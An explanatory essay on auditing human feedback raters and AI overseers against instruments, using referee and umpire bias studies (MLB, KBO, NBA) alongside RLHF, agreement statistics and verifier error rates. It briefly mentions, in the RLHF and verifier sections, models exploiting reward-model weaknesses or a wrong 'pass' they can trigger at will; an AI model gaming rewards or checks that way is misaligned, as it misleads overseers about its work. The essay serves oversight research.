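# Measuring bias and error in human feedback raters: lessons from referee studies

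## Why check human raters against an instrument?

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgments of an AI system's outputs. Developers use these judgments to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and to compare one model with another. Raters label or compare outputs to provide this feedback. Some are contract workers, and others are specialists such as doctors or programmers. Overseers come in later. They review what an AI system has produced or is about to do, and can accept the work, correct it or stop it. For example, an engineer who approves an AI agent's code before it goes live is an overseer.

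Raters and overseers make mistakes, and they can lean in a predictable direction. Measuring how often they err, and in which direction, requires something to compare their judgments with, and often only other people's judgments are available. Sports officials (referees, umpires and line judges) make thousands of similar decisions in public, and in several sports a tracking system records where the ball actually went. Researchers have used such records to look for favouritism and fatigue, and some of their methods may carry over to AI work.

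### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

Human judgments usually shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that has already learned to predict text and imitate answers written by people. The practical reason for going further is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). RLHF then takes three steps.

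1. Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check an up-to-date source. The rater preferred the second answer.
2. Developers train a reward model on many such choices. It gives every answer a score and so predicts which of two answers a person would prefer.
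3. Developers train the language model towards answers with a high reward. They add a penalty for straying far from the model they started with, because otherwise the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model and get no better.

The second step usually rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

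Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no zero that anyone could check, and *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward model as a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device". It also points out that one choice reveals little. The rater in the South African example may have valued the right name, the caution or the extra detail, and only many further comparisons could separate these.

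Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the Bradley–Terry formula from a model of a fallible rater. The rater perceives each answer's reward plus a random error, and picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. The formula follows if the errors are independent and all have the standard Gumbel distribution.

That picture allows only for random mistakes, which are as likely to help one answer as the other. If raters regularly credit long answers with a quality they lack, the fitted scores absorb that error because the formula has no separate term for it, and the reward model rates length as if it were quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions behind the whole procedure: that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many raters recovers the true signal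 when they disagree. They argue that one should test the first two before working on the third. Much the same holds for accuracy, since a better way of combining judgments is of limited use to a developer who does not know how good the judgments are.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

A common check on raters is to give several of them the same item and count how often they agree. This measures consistency, as *Counting on Consensus* (2026) explains in an overview of agreement statistics, and raw agreement can make raters look more reliable than they are. If two raters each mark 90% of answers "safe" and the rest "unsafe" at random, without reading them, they will agree on 82% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a widely used statistic, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that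 difference could have had, so these two raters score zero.

Correcting agreement for chance does not remove mistakes that raters share. Three raters might each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three agree on only 52% of questions, but their unanimous answers are right more than 98% of the time, and a majority vote over all the questions is right about 90% of the time. If they all err on the same questions, perhaps because they believe the same fluent but false sentence, they agree on every question, but their majority vote is right only 80% of the time.

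Raters can easily make the same mistakes because they use the same interface, follow the same instructions and read the same text. *JABER* (2026), a proposal for quality control in data labelling, lists response length, presentation order and the model that produced the text as cues that can bias judgments in the same direction. A method that assumes raters are independent will then treat their agreement as strong evidence of correctness. Low agreement is no easier to interpret, since it may come from carelessness or from instructions that allow more than one valid answer.

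Some teams measure accuracy separately from agreement. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of AI models as judges, three trained raters scored every item. The researchers calculated how often the raters agreed and compared their scores with those of a more expert team on a random subset of 210 items. This improves on measuring agreement alone, but the more expert team had trained on the same guidelines, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake common to both teams.

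An instrument avoids this difficulty by providing instrumented ground truth, a record of the right answer that does not depend on the person being examined. This record can come from a sensor, a test that runs code, or a program that checks a mathematical proof. It can also come from a planted fault, a defect deliberately put into a piece of work to see whether a reviewer finds it.

### What a tracking system records

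A baseball umpire has a fraction of a second to judge whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, a region over home plate whose height depends on the batter. A tracking system also measures the path of the ball, so a researcher can later compare the call with the measurement for every pitch the umpire judged that season.

Checking an umpire's calls against a tracking system has several advantages over using a panel of raters. A loud crowd may influence the umpire, but not the measured position of the ball. The record covers routine calls as well as disputed ones, and it includes the circumstances of each call, such as who was batting, which team was at home, and how late in the game it was. Researchers can therefore test whether wrong calls are correlated with factors that should have made no difference. Tracking systems also have faults, so "ground truth" here means a better and more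 independent measurement, not a perfect one.

With such a record, one can separate raters' errors into bias and noise. An error is a judgment that differs from the right answer under a stated standard. Bias is error that leans in one direction or depends on something that should not matter, and noise is error that varies without a consistent direction. Suppose someone plants exactly five factual mistakes in each of five answers that had none, then asks three raters to count the mistakes in each answer.

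| | Mistakes counted in the five answers | Average error (bias) | Variance around that average (noise) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 3, 7, 5, 4, 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Rater 3 | 1, 5, 3, 2, 4 | −2 | 2 | 6 |

The last column is the squared bias plus the noise; for Rater 3, 4 + 2 = 6. Separating bias from noise matters because they call for different remedies. Averaging the counts of many people like Rater 2 gives a result close to five, but averaging the counts of people like Rater 1 gives three, no matter how many are hired. Rater 1 is also the most consistent of the three, so a check of consistency alone would rank that rater first.

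An average error of zero does not rule out bias, either. If a rater counts two mistakes too many in answers from one company's model and two too few in answers from another's, the errors average to zero. The researcher can see the bias only by sorting the errors by company, just as a study of home advantage sorts an umpire's errors by team.

### Two kinds of mistake

Many decisions are a choice between two actions rather than a count. An overseer who approves or rejects a piece of work can make two mistakes, approving bad work or rejecting good work.

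| | The work has a fault | The work is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer rejects it** | Correct (a hit) | Mistake (a false alarm) |
| **Overseer approves it** | Mistake (a miss) | Correct |

An umpire's calls fit the same table. Calling a strike on a pitch outside the zone is one kind of mistake, and calling a ball on a pitch inside it is the other. A single accuracy figure combines the two, so it doesn't show how many of each a person makes. Those numbers depend on both the person's ability to tell the cases apart and their decision threshold, which is how much evidence they need before giving one answer rather than the other.

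Signal detection theory separates an overseer's ability from their threshold for rejecting work. It assumes that every piece of work arouses some level of suspicion, and that the overseer rejects whatever exceeds the threshold. Faulty work arouses more suspicion than sound work on average, but the two ranges overlap. Ability, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of their shared spread. Researchers estimate it as z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Here are three invented overseers, who each review 100 faulty and 100 sound pieces of work.

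| | Faulty pieces rejected | Sound pieces rejected | Correct decisions | Ability (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient overseer | 60 | 11 | 149 of 200 | 1.5 |
| Strict overseer | 89 | 40 | 149 of 200 | 1.5 |
| More able overseer | 89 | 11 | 178 of 200 | 2.5 |

The lenient and the strict overseer have the same accuracy and ability. They differ only in threshold, which affects whether their mistakes fall more on users, who receive the faults they miss, or on people whose sound work they send back. Telling the lenient overseer to be tougher will catch more faults but also send back more good work. Catching more faults without sending back more good work takes greater ability, which might come from training, better tools or more time.

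The right threshold depends on how common faults are and how much harm a missed one would do. The strict overseer is the better choice when a missed fault could wipe a customer's database, and the lenient one is better when only one piece in ten is faulty and a miss does little harm. A threshold becomes a bias when it changes with something irrelevant. For instance, an official who needs less evidence to call a foul on the visitors than on the home side is biased, even if that official sees every incident equally well.

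People who label text can also differ in threshold. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on news articles, reports that one annotator marked signs of "negativity bias" far more readily than another, and attributes their disagreements to "a difference in threshold rather than scattered judgments". We cannot tell from their labels alone which annotator had the better threshold.

### A ball has a location

The comparison with sport has a limit that affects every method one might borrow from it. A pitch crosses the plate at some point whether or not anyone sees it, but there may be no such fact about which answer is more helpful. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" means informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. Three careful raters can therefore choose differently without any of them misreading the answers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026)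 argues that the assumption of a single right answer becomes harder to defend when disagreement follows stable differences between people.

Sport also needs a rule book to turn the position measured by the tracking system into a strike. Instructions to raters serve the same purpose but are often far looser. Some items can therefore be audited more fully than others. In the South African example, anyone can look up who held the office on the day of the question. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology, and the other suggests saying that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. Most people would prefer the apology, but no sensor or test could confirm that it is the better answer.

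Even where a right answer exists, raters and overseers increasingly cannot see it for themselves. AI models now finish tasks that take skilled people a day or more, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The length of these tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR expresses the trend as a "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that it expects a model to complete with a given reliability, often 50%. The figure describes the task's difficulty, not how long the model spends on it. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

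An overseer may receive a day's worth of work from a model well before the day is over. Redoing the work to check it would use up the time the model saved. Approving it unread would let errors through, because at the 50% horizon the model fails as often as it succeeds. METR can score its own tasks because it mostly chooses ones with clear criteria that a program can evaluate, but it warns that most jobs are not like that. Developers most need human judgment for work that no program can score.

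In an hour, the overseer can only read the summary, see whether the tests passed and look closely at a few parts. The verdict therefore rests more on signs of quality than on quality itself, whereas an umpire sees the pitch he is judging. This is a strong argument for planted faults and for known-answer items, which are tasks with an established answer that a developer mixes into a rater's ordinary work. Because the developer knows the answers to both in advance, they can score the rater without first checking all of a model's work.

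## How far can the instrument itself be trusted?

When an umpire and a tracking system disagree about a pitch, the umpire may have misjudged it, the system may have put the ball in the wrong place, or the system may have placed the ball correctly but applied a different strike zone from the one the umpire had in mind. An auditor therefore has to ask how accurately any instrument measures and, separately, who chose the standard it applies, because better cameras improve only the accuracy.

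### Small errors of measurement

Since the 2026 season, Major League Baseball (MLB) has let players appeal ball-strike calls to an automated system that uses Hawk-Eye cameras. According to the encyclopedia article *Automated Ball-Strike System*, MLB officials put the median error at about 0.16 inches (4 mm) and are 99% confident that the reported position of a pitch is within 0.48 inches (12 mm) of its true position. The system gives a verdict however close the pitch is. ABC7's *MLB 2026* (2026) reported that a dozen appeals in the first four days of the season concerned pitches within the stated margin of error.

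A measurement error of half an inch doesn't change the call on a pitch that misses the plate by a foot. But small errors matter a lot when counting mismatches between a person and the instrument, because skilled people make few mistakes, so the instrument's own mistakes make up a large part of the count. Suppose a rater answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 5% wrong, while the instrument gets 2% wrong, independently of the rater.

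| | Instrument right | Instrument wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater right** | 9,310 | 190 |
| **Rater wrong** | 490 | 10 |

The two disagree on 680 questions, so the observed mismatch is 6.8%. The rater is right in 190 of these cases, or about 28%. On another ten questions both are wrong, and the audit counts the rater as correct. The problem is worse for more accurate raters. For a rater who errs on 1% of questions, the mismatch is about 3%, and the rater is right in two-thirds of the mismatches.

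An auditor who knows the instrument's error rate can correct for it. If m is the observed mismatch rate and i is the instrument's error rate, the rater's error rate is (m − i) / (1 − 2i), which here gives (0.068 − 0.02) / 0.96 = 5%. This gives the rater's overall error rate but doesn't show which of the 680 mismatches were the rater's errors. The formula also assumes that the rater and the instrument err independently, which is doubtful when the same items are hard for both, such as pitches on the edge of the strike zone.

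Instrument error that is equal across groups slightly understates real differences between them. With a 2% instrument error, a rater who errs on 5% of one company's answers and 10% of another's shows mismatches of 6.8% and 11.6%, a gap of 4.8 points where the true gap is 5. Uneven error is more dangerous. Suppose the rater errs on 5% of both companies' answers, but the instrument errs on 1% of the first company's and 6% of the second's, perhaps because the second company's model formats its answers unusually. The mismatches are then 5.9% and 10.4%, so the audit shows nearly twice the apparent error rate for the second company even though the rater treats both alike. A larger sample only makes this false finding look more certain, so the auditor has to check the instrument separately for each group.

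### Who drew the strike zone?

MLB's rulebook long described a zone that reached from just below the kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, with the batter in his stance. The automated zone is a flat rectangle over the middle of the plate. MLB describes it as 17 inches wide, running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. The same pitch can be a strike in one zone and a ball in the other. A batter who crouches lowers the top of the rulebook zone but not the top of the automated one, and a dropping ball can pass above the rectangle and still enter the rulebook's three-dimensional zone at the back of the plate.

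MLB took seven years to settle on this design, according to *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with league executives and fans, visits to games and umpire camps, and archives. KTVU's *Robot umpires coming to MLB in 2026 under new challenge system* reports that the league tried a zone 19 inches wide in 2022, then narrowed it to 17. The old rulebook did not set a clear standard either, because it defined the zone but also made the umpire's judgment final. Wang and colleagues argue that the system is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. Fans they interviewed praised it for "correct" calls even though its zone differed from the rulebook's.

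The strike zone in Korea's top league currently reaches 55.75% of the batter's height, so for a 182 cm batter it ends about 4 cm higher than MLB's. If the bottom of the ball crosses the plate at a height of 99 cm, the pitch to that batter is a strike in Korea and a ball in MLB, even if both tracking systems measure it perfectly.

A standard also includes how much leeway the person gets. When MLB grades its umpires, it does not count every call on the wrong side of the line as a mistake. For years it allowed two inches outside the edge of the zone, which Ronan, writing for *Referee* magazine, explains as an allowance for the width of the ball and for pitches that only nick the corner. In 2025 MLB narrowed the margin to three-quarters of an inch on either side of the edge, according to FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2*. An MLB official confirmed that the margin had shrunk, and the change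 was part of a labour agreement with the umpires' union, as CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires, leading to fewer called strikes* (2025) reported. (Early accounts placed the old two inches on both sides of the edge, and The Athletic, which broke the story, later corrected this.)

The old margin was about four times the largest tracking error that MLB now quotes, so uncertainty about the ball's position cannot explain all of it. It was also lopsided, because an umpire got credit for calling a strike on a pitch an inch and a half outside the zone but not for calling a ball on a pitch half an inch inside it. Both gradings are reversed under the new margin, which gives an unsure umpire more reason to call a ball. Umpires' overall accuracy, measured against the zone without any margin, rose to a record 92.83% in 2025, but their accuracy on pitches inside the zone fell by 1.7 percentage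 points, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*. That pattern fits a change in umpires' threshold for calling a strike better than a general improvement in how well they see pitches.

The choice of margin changes published error rates too. UmpScorecards, a website that grades umpires, used to penalise them only for near-certain mistakes. In 2026 it adopted MLB's automated zone with no tolerance. UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* estimates that dropping the tolerance adds about 1.5 mistakes per 100 pitches and that the new zone adds roughly another 0.5. An umpire who makes the same calls as before the change could therefore score about two points lower.

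Auditors of raters have to make similar choices. If a reference panel scored an answer 7 out of 10 and the rater gave it 6, the auditor must decide whether that counts as a mistake, preferably before looking at the rater's results.

### What changed when a machine replaced the umpires

In 2024 the Korea Baseball Organization became the first top-tier league to automate every ball-strike call. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (Cho and Lee, 2026) compares three seasons of human calls with three of automated ones. The data cover 1,203,755 pitches from 2021 to 2026, of which 657,201 needed a call because the batter did not swing.

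The league's rules don't specify how to call a pitch when only part of the ball passes through the zone, so Cho and Lee compared 16 versions of the rule with the machine's calls. Requiring the whole ball to be inside the zone reproduced at most 93.0% of the calls, while requiring any part of it to touch the zone reproduced 98.6%. When they applied this looser version to the seasons called by human umpires, it agreed with 91.4% of calls in 2022 and 91.6% in 2023. Most of the disagreements were balls called on pitches inside the zone.

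The 98.6% match shows how well the researchers worked out the rule, not how accurately the system tracks pitches. The calls and the coordinates come from the same system, so if its cameras placed every pitch 2 cm too high, both would shift together and the match would be just as good. Some of the remaining mismatch comes from the batters' heights. The match rises to 99.1% with the heights the system itself uses, which differ from the officially registered ones by a little over a centimetre for the typical batter. If the system has a batter 2 cm too tall, it puts the top of his zone about 1.1 cm too high on every pitch he sees, an error that doesn't affect other batters.

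Cho and Lee also checked whether the tracking had drifted. For the same pitcher and type of pitch, the height of the ball soon after release changed by no more than 1.8 cm between seasons. They could not independently verify the coordinates from before 2024, which the human agreement rate depends on. They did find that the source had changed the reference point of its trajectories in July 2026. Ignoring this change would have raised the apparent height of pitches by 12 to 19 cm.

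The study's main idea is to divide the gap between human and machine calls into two parts. *Discretion* is how far an umpire's call shifts with the circumstances of the pitch, such as the count (the balls and strikes so far), the batter's reputation or how the catcher receives the ball. *Geometry* is the difference between the machine's zone and the zone umpires call on average. In an invented example, the machine always calls a strike on pitches at a certain spot. Umpires call strikes on 60% of those pitches, but on only 53% when the batter already has two strikes. With two strikes, human and machine therefore differ by 47 percentage points, 40 from geometry and 7 from discretion.

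| | Human umpires, 2022–2023 | Machine, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Discretion, on pitches near the edge** | | |
| Change in strike calls when the batter is ahead in the count | +6.1 points | None detectable |
| Change in strike calls when the batter has two strikes | −6.7 points | None detectable |
| Change in strike calls for star batters | −1.5 points | Close to zero |
| **Discretion, on all called pitches** | | |
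| Spread between catchers in strike calls (standard deviation) | 0.93 points | 0.14 points |
| **Geometry** | | |
| Strikes called in the upper third of the zone | 86.2% | 100% |
| Strikes called just below the zone | 33.1% | 17.8% |
| Strikes called on the inside edge, left-handed pitcher and batter | 21.5% | 42.2% |
| Strikes called on the outside edge, right-handed pitcher and batter | 50.4% | 38.9% |
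| Top of the zone for the tallest batters | About 105 cm | 110 cm |

The effects of the count meet the definition of bias, since the batter being ahead does not change what the rule defines as a strike. The catcher's influence comes from "framing", the skill of receiving a pitch so that it looks like a strike. Under human umpires, a catcher's results in one half of a season's games predicted his results in the other half well, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.81, so this was a lasting skill at influencing the umpire. Under the machine, the correlations were indistinguishable from zero. The study found no sign that umpires favoured the home team's batters.

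The evidence on star batters is weaker. Stars may receive different pitches from other batters, so the researchers measured favouritism by comparing pitches that crossed the plate at nearly the same place. When they grouped locations into squares of about 6 cm instead of 3 cm, the drop in the star advantage under the machine was 0.66 points instead of 1.15 and was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they counted only the top 10% of batters as stars.

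Geometry includes disagreement about the rule, but also differences that are harder to defend and ordinary noise. Umpires put the top of the zone at nearly the same height for everyone, about 102 cm for the shortest batters and 105 cm for the tallest, whereas the machine's zone rises with the batter's height. A league that wanted one fixed zone for all batters could have defended the umpires' practice. Their treatment of left-handed pitchers is harder to defend, because no written zone depends on which arm the pitcher uses. Noise enters because an umpire who accepts the machine's zone but sees its edge imperfectly will still call some strikes balls, which lowers the average that the researchers compare with the machine. So it would be wrong to treat discretion as the umpires' error and geometry as legitimate disagreement.

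Few of these differences had much effect on games. Even for left-handed pitchers facing left-handed batters, the most affected pairing, the machine's zone would have added only one strike in every 23 turns at bat. Favouritism towards stars was worth about one run per batter per season.

The same distinction between discretion and geometry applies to raters. Raters are using discretion if their choices depend on something the guidelines never mention, such as which answer appeared first. If they consistently draw the line between "safe" and "unsafe" in a different place from the reference answers, the difference is one of geometry, and the auditor should reread the guidelines before blaming them.

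### Which instruments exist for AI work?

AI work has no tracking cameras, but it has several substitutes. Each establishes something narrower than "this work is good".

| Instrument | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem |
| Unit tests (short programs that run code and check the result) | The code gave the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the expected results are right |
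| Reference answer | The answer matches the one on file | Whether the filed answer is right, and whether a different-looking answer is equivalent |
| Expert adjudication | A better-qualified person reached this verdict | Whether another expert, or other guidelines, would give the same one |
| Planted fault | This particular defect is present | Whether the rest of the work is sound, and whether real faults look similar |

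The evidence on how often such checks fail comes mostly from AI training, where developers now often use an automatic verifier in place of a reward model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these verifiers' errors. Programs that compare a model's answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers, since the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "1/2" and "0.5". On mathematics, they accept very few wrong answers but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. The references contain mistakes as well. About 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used dataset for grading steps of mathematical reasoning, are wrong.

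Unit tests more often err the other way, accepting wrong programs because a short list of tests can miss bugs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the original tests for a set of simple programming problems accepted 15.3% of the samples that a longer list of tests rejected. But only about half of those programs turned out to be wrong on inspection, so the longer list also rejected correct programs. When language models wrote tests to fill such gaps, 61.9% of the tests rejected a solution known to be correct.

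Proof checkers are the strongest of these instruments. Lean, a widely used one, reliably confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person or a model must first translate the original problem into that statement, and this translation is the weak point. One system that translated answers automatically before proving them reached 84.5% precision, so about 15% of the answers it passed were wrong. For a result that matters, an expert should read the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

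Many developers also use a language model as the verifier. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, one verifier had 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (correct answers rejected). If these are shares of the wrong and the correct answers respectively, the verifier shrinks any real difference between two models to 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about half, of its true size. A model that answers 70% of problems correctly would score 68.7%, and one that answers 60% correctly would score 63.7%. Nine leading models used as judges tended to make the same mistakes, so together they provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

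Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. In training, random errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to exploit a wrong "pass" that it can trigger at will. The structure of errors also matters in an audit. One verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If a developer gave the hard problems to its specialists and judged their work against this verifier, specialists who never made a mistake would appear to approve a lot of bad work. A verifier also doesn't keep the accuracy it had when last tested. As the model that wrote the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers this verifier caught fell from 68% to 17%.

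Experts can judge work that no program can score, but this again relies on one person's judgment to check another's. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an expert re-examined 30 recorded runs in which an AI agent used websites to carry out a task. Annotators for an earlier benchmark had labelled all 30 as successes, but the expert judged eight to be failures. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. However, the expert was applying the researchers' own guidelines, so some of the eight may reflect a stricter standard rather than an annotator's oversight.

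Planted faults avoid much of this problem, but they give firmer evidence about misses than about false alarms. Suppose an auditor mixes faulty pieces with 100 that everyone believes to be sound, but five of the 100 contain a fault nobody has noticed. An overseer who correctly rejects only those five of the 100 will be recorded as having a 5% false alarm rate. Rejections of supposedly sound pieces should therefore be rechecked before they are counted as errors. The planted faults also need to resemble real ones, since an overseer who spots every misspelled variable name may still miss a flawed design.

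### Annotators who read a verifier's reasoning

Rosset and colleagues also tested what happens when people see an instrument's verdict. They built a verifier that goes through the screenshots of an agent's run and gives a process score for how well the agent worked and an outcome verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it cannot pass can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. On one set of runs by the same agent, a benchmark's original verifier reported 74.6% success, while the new one reported 49.0% for process and 37.9% for outcome. These rates differ partly because the verifiers differ in accuracy and partly because they apply different standards. The researchers decided, for instance, that users would forgive rounding $5.95 to $6 but not an unrequested purchase.

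Outside annotators then judged 106 runs, with at least two people on each. They gave their own verdicts before seeing the verifier's verdict and scores, then said whether they agreed with it. They changed 34 of their outcome judgments (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. The verifier had usually identified a failure that the annotator had missed. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters but picked a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results. The annotator had trusted the result because the method looked careful.

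An independent reader could confirm a mistake like that from the screenshot. But the researchers had no separate record of the correct verdicts for all 34 changes, so the totals do not show how many were corrections and how many were deference to the verifier. Asking people whether they agree with a verdict also encourages them to say yes. Cohen's kappa between the annotators and the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63 after the annotators saw its reasoning, while kappa between annotators fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Researchers could separate correction from deference by showing some annotators a false criticism of a successful run and counting how many accept it.

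## How have studies shown that referees favour the home side or their own race?

Before most stadiums had tracking systems, researchers looked for racial bias by comparing officials with one another. If officials are assigned to games at random, a strict one may call more fouls than a lenient one, but the gap in fouls between black and white players should be the same whoever officiates. If the gap varies with the officials' race, then their race, or something correlated with it, is probably affecting the calls. This method doesn't require knowing which calls were correct, which makes it attractive for studying human raters.

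### Fouls in basketball

*Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* (Price and Wolfers, 2007) covers 13 seasons of the National Basketball Association (NBA), from 1991–92 to 2003–04. The published statistics list the fouls called on each player and name the game's three referees, but don't show which referee called each foul. Price and Wolfers therefore tested whether the number of fouls called on a player varied with the racial make-up of the crew. They had 266,984 observations, each covering one player in one game. They classed players and referees as black or not, mainly from photographs and published guides, and called everyone who wasn't classed as black "white".

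Price and Wolfers first checked how the NBA assigned referees, because their comparison would fail if white crews worked rougher games. The league describes its assignments as "completely arbitrary". They tested whether teams with more black starters tended to get more or fewer white referees, and found a statistically significant relationship in one season out of 13, about what chance would produce.

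Next they had to compare like with like. White players had more fouls called on them, 4.97 per 48 minutes (the length of a game) against 4.33 for black players, largely because they were taller, heavier and about three times as likely to play centre. A regression deals with this by giving every player a separate baseline, called a fixed effect, and doing the same for every referee. A player who fouls often, or a referee who is strict with everyone, then can't produce the result. In simplified form the regression is:

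foul rate = β₁(W × B) + β₂W + β₃B + player effects + referee effects + other controls + error

W is the fraction of the crew that is white, and B is 1 for a black player and 0 for a white one. β₁ measures how the gap between black and white players changes as the crew goes from all black to all white. The β₂ and β₃ terms drop out once every referee and player has a baseline. The example below uses invented foul rates.

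| | Black players | White players | Gap (black − white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All-white crew** | 4.5 | 4.8 | −0.3 |
| **All-black crew** | 4.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |

White players get more fouls under both crews, but the gap is 0.2 smaller when the crew is white, so β₁ is −0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.2. Economists call this a difference in differences.

The actual estimates of β₁ were close to that, ranging from 0.12 to 0.21 fouls per 48 minutes across nine versions of the regression, or roughly 2.5% to 4.5% of the average foul rate. The strictest version, which compared only team-mates in the same game, gave 0.19. For someone who plays 30 minutes a game, an effect of 0.2 means one extra foul every eight games when the crew changes between all-black and all-white, and all-black crews worked fewer than 3% of games. Many NBA games are close, however, and Price and Wolfers estimate that changing the race of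 one referee typically shifts a team's chance of winning by about one percentage point.

Players might also have behaved differently under different crews. If they had played more aggressively under referees of another race, their steals and blocked shots should have risen along with their fouls, but steals and blocks fell slightly, if anything. Free-throw accuracy, which does not depend on the referee's judgment, did not change with the crew. White referees might also penalise certain styles of play more heavily, and those styles might be more common among black players. Price and Wolfers let the effect of white referees vary with a player's height, position and playing statistics, and β₁ stayed at about 0.2. This check covers only the aspects of style that the statistics record.

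### Which referees are biased?

If someone reviewed every game in the invented example on video to find out how often the players really fouled, several different answers would fit the table.

| True foul rate, black players | True foul rate, white players | What the referees are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4.8 | White crews are accurate and black crews favour black players |
| 4.4 | 4.9 | Black crews are accurate and white crews favour white players |
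| 4.45 | 4.85 | Each favours its own race by the same amount |
| 4.2 | 5.0 | Both favour white players, white crews more so |

β₁ is 0.2 in every row. It measures how far apart the two groups of officials are, and a bias that both groups share cancels out. Price and Wolfers acknowledge that their design is poorly suited to showing which referees are responsible, because that would take a baseline free of discrimination.

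The raw figures don't settle it either. Black players had 4.32 fouls per 48 minutes under all-white crews and 4.42 under all-black ones, while white players had 4.90 and 5.25. Price and Wolfers infer that the bias mainly affects white players, whom white referees favour or black referees penalise. But in a blog post, *Racial bias in basketball fouls*, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested that black referees may just be tougher in general. If they call 0.1 more fouls on everybody, nearly all of the remaining difference is in fouls called on white players. If they call 0.35 more, they show no bias against white players and are lenient towards black ones.

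CBS News' *Study On Race Calls Foul On NBA Referees* missed this distinction when it reported that white referees penalised black players more often than white ones. In the raw data, they penalised black players less often (4.32 against 4.90). The claim makes sense only after adjusting for each player's expected foul rate. When Price and Wolfers made such an adjustment, 43 of 55 white referees leaned towards white players and 18 of 29 black referees leaned towards black ones, but they warned that this reading requires much stronger assumptions.

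The estimates for individual referees were also very uncertain, and none stood out as especially biased. Gelman recommended partial pooling, which moves each person's estimate towards the group average, and further for people with less data. Suppose one referee's few games suggest a bias of 0.6 fouls, while the group average is 0.1. If the referee's own figure gets a weight of one-fifth, the pooled estimate is 0.2. An auditor who skips this step will tend to accuse the raters with the fewest decisions, because small samples produce the most extreme figures.

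The NBA rejected the finding and cited its own study, which used internal records of which referee called each foul. It would not release those records. Wolfers read the league's report and argued that its statistics also showed own-race bias, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Study indicates racial bias in NBA refereeing*. The original study's lack of data on who called each foul is a weakness, and one outside expert quoted in that article thought it ruled out firm conclusions. But if referees are assigned to games arbitrarily, the missing names mostly make the estimate less precise and wouldn't create a link between fouls and the crew's race. The league could have ended the dispute over its own numbers quickly by publishing them with the referees' names removed.

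### Strikes in baseball, with and without scrutiny

In baseball the umpire behind home plate calls every pitch that the batter lets pass, so there is no doubt about who made the decision. Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2007), in *Strike Three*, collected the pitches from three MLB seasons, 2004 to 2006. About 1.13 million of them needed a call. Umpires rotate, each working behind the plate every fourth game, and the researchers found no sign that teams matched their pitchers to particular umpires. Their regression has the same logic as the basketball one:

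strike call = γ₁M + umpire, pitcher, batter and catcher effects + other controls + error

The strike call is 1 for a strike and 0 for a ball. M is 1 if the umpire and pitcher belong to the same racial or ethnic group, and 0 otherwise. The controls include the inning, the score and the count, since pitchers aim differently when they are behind.

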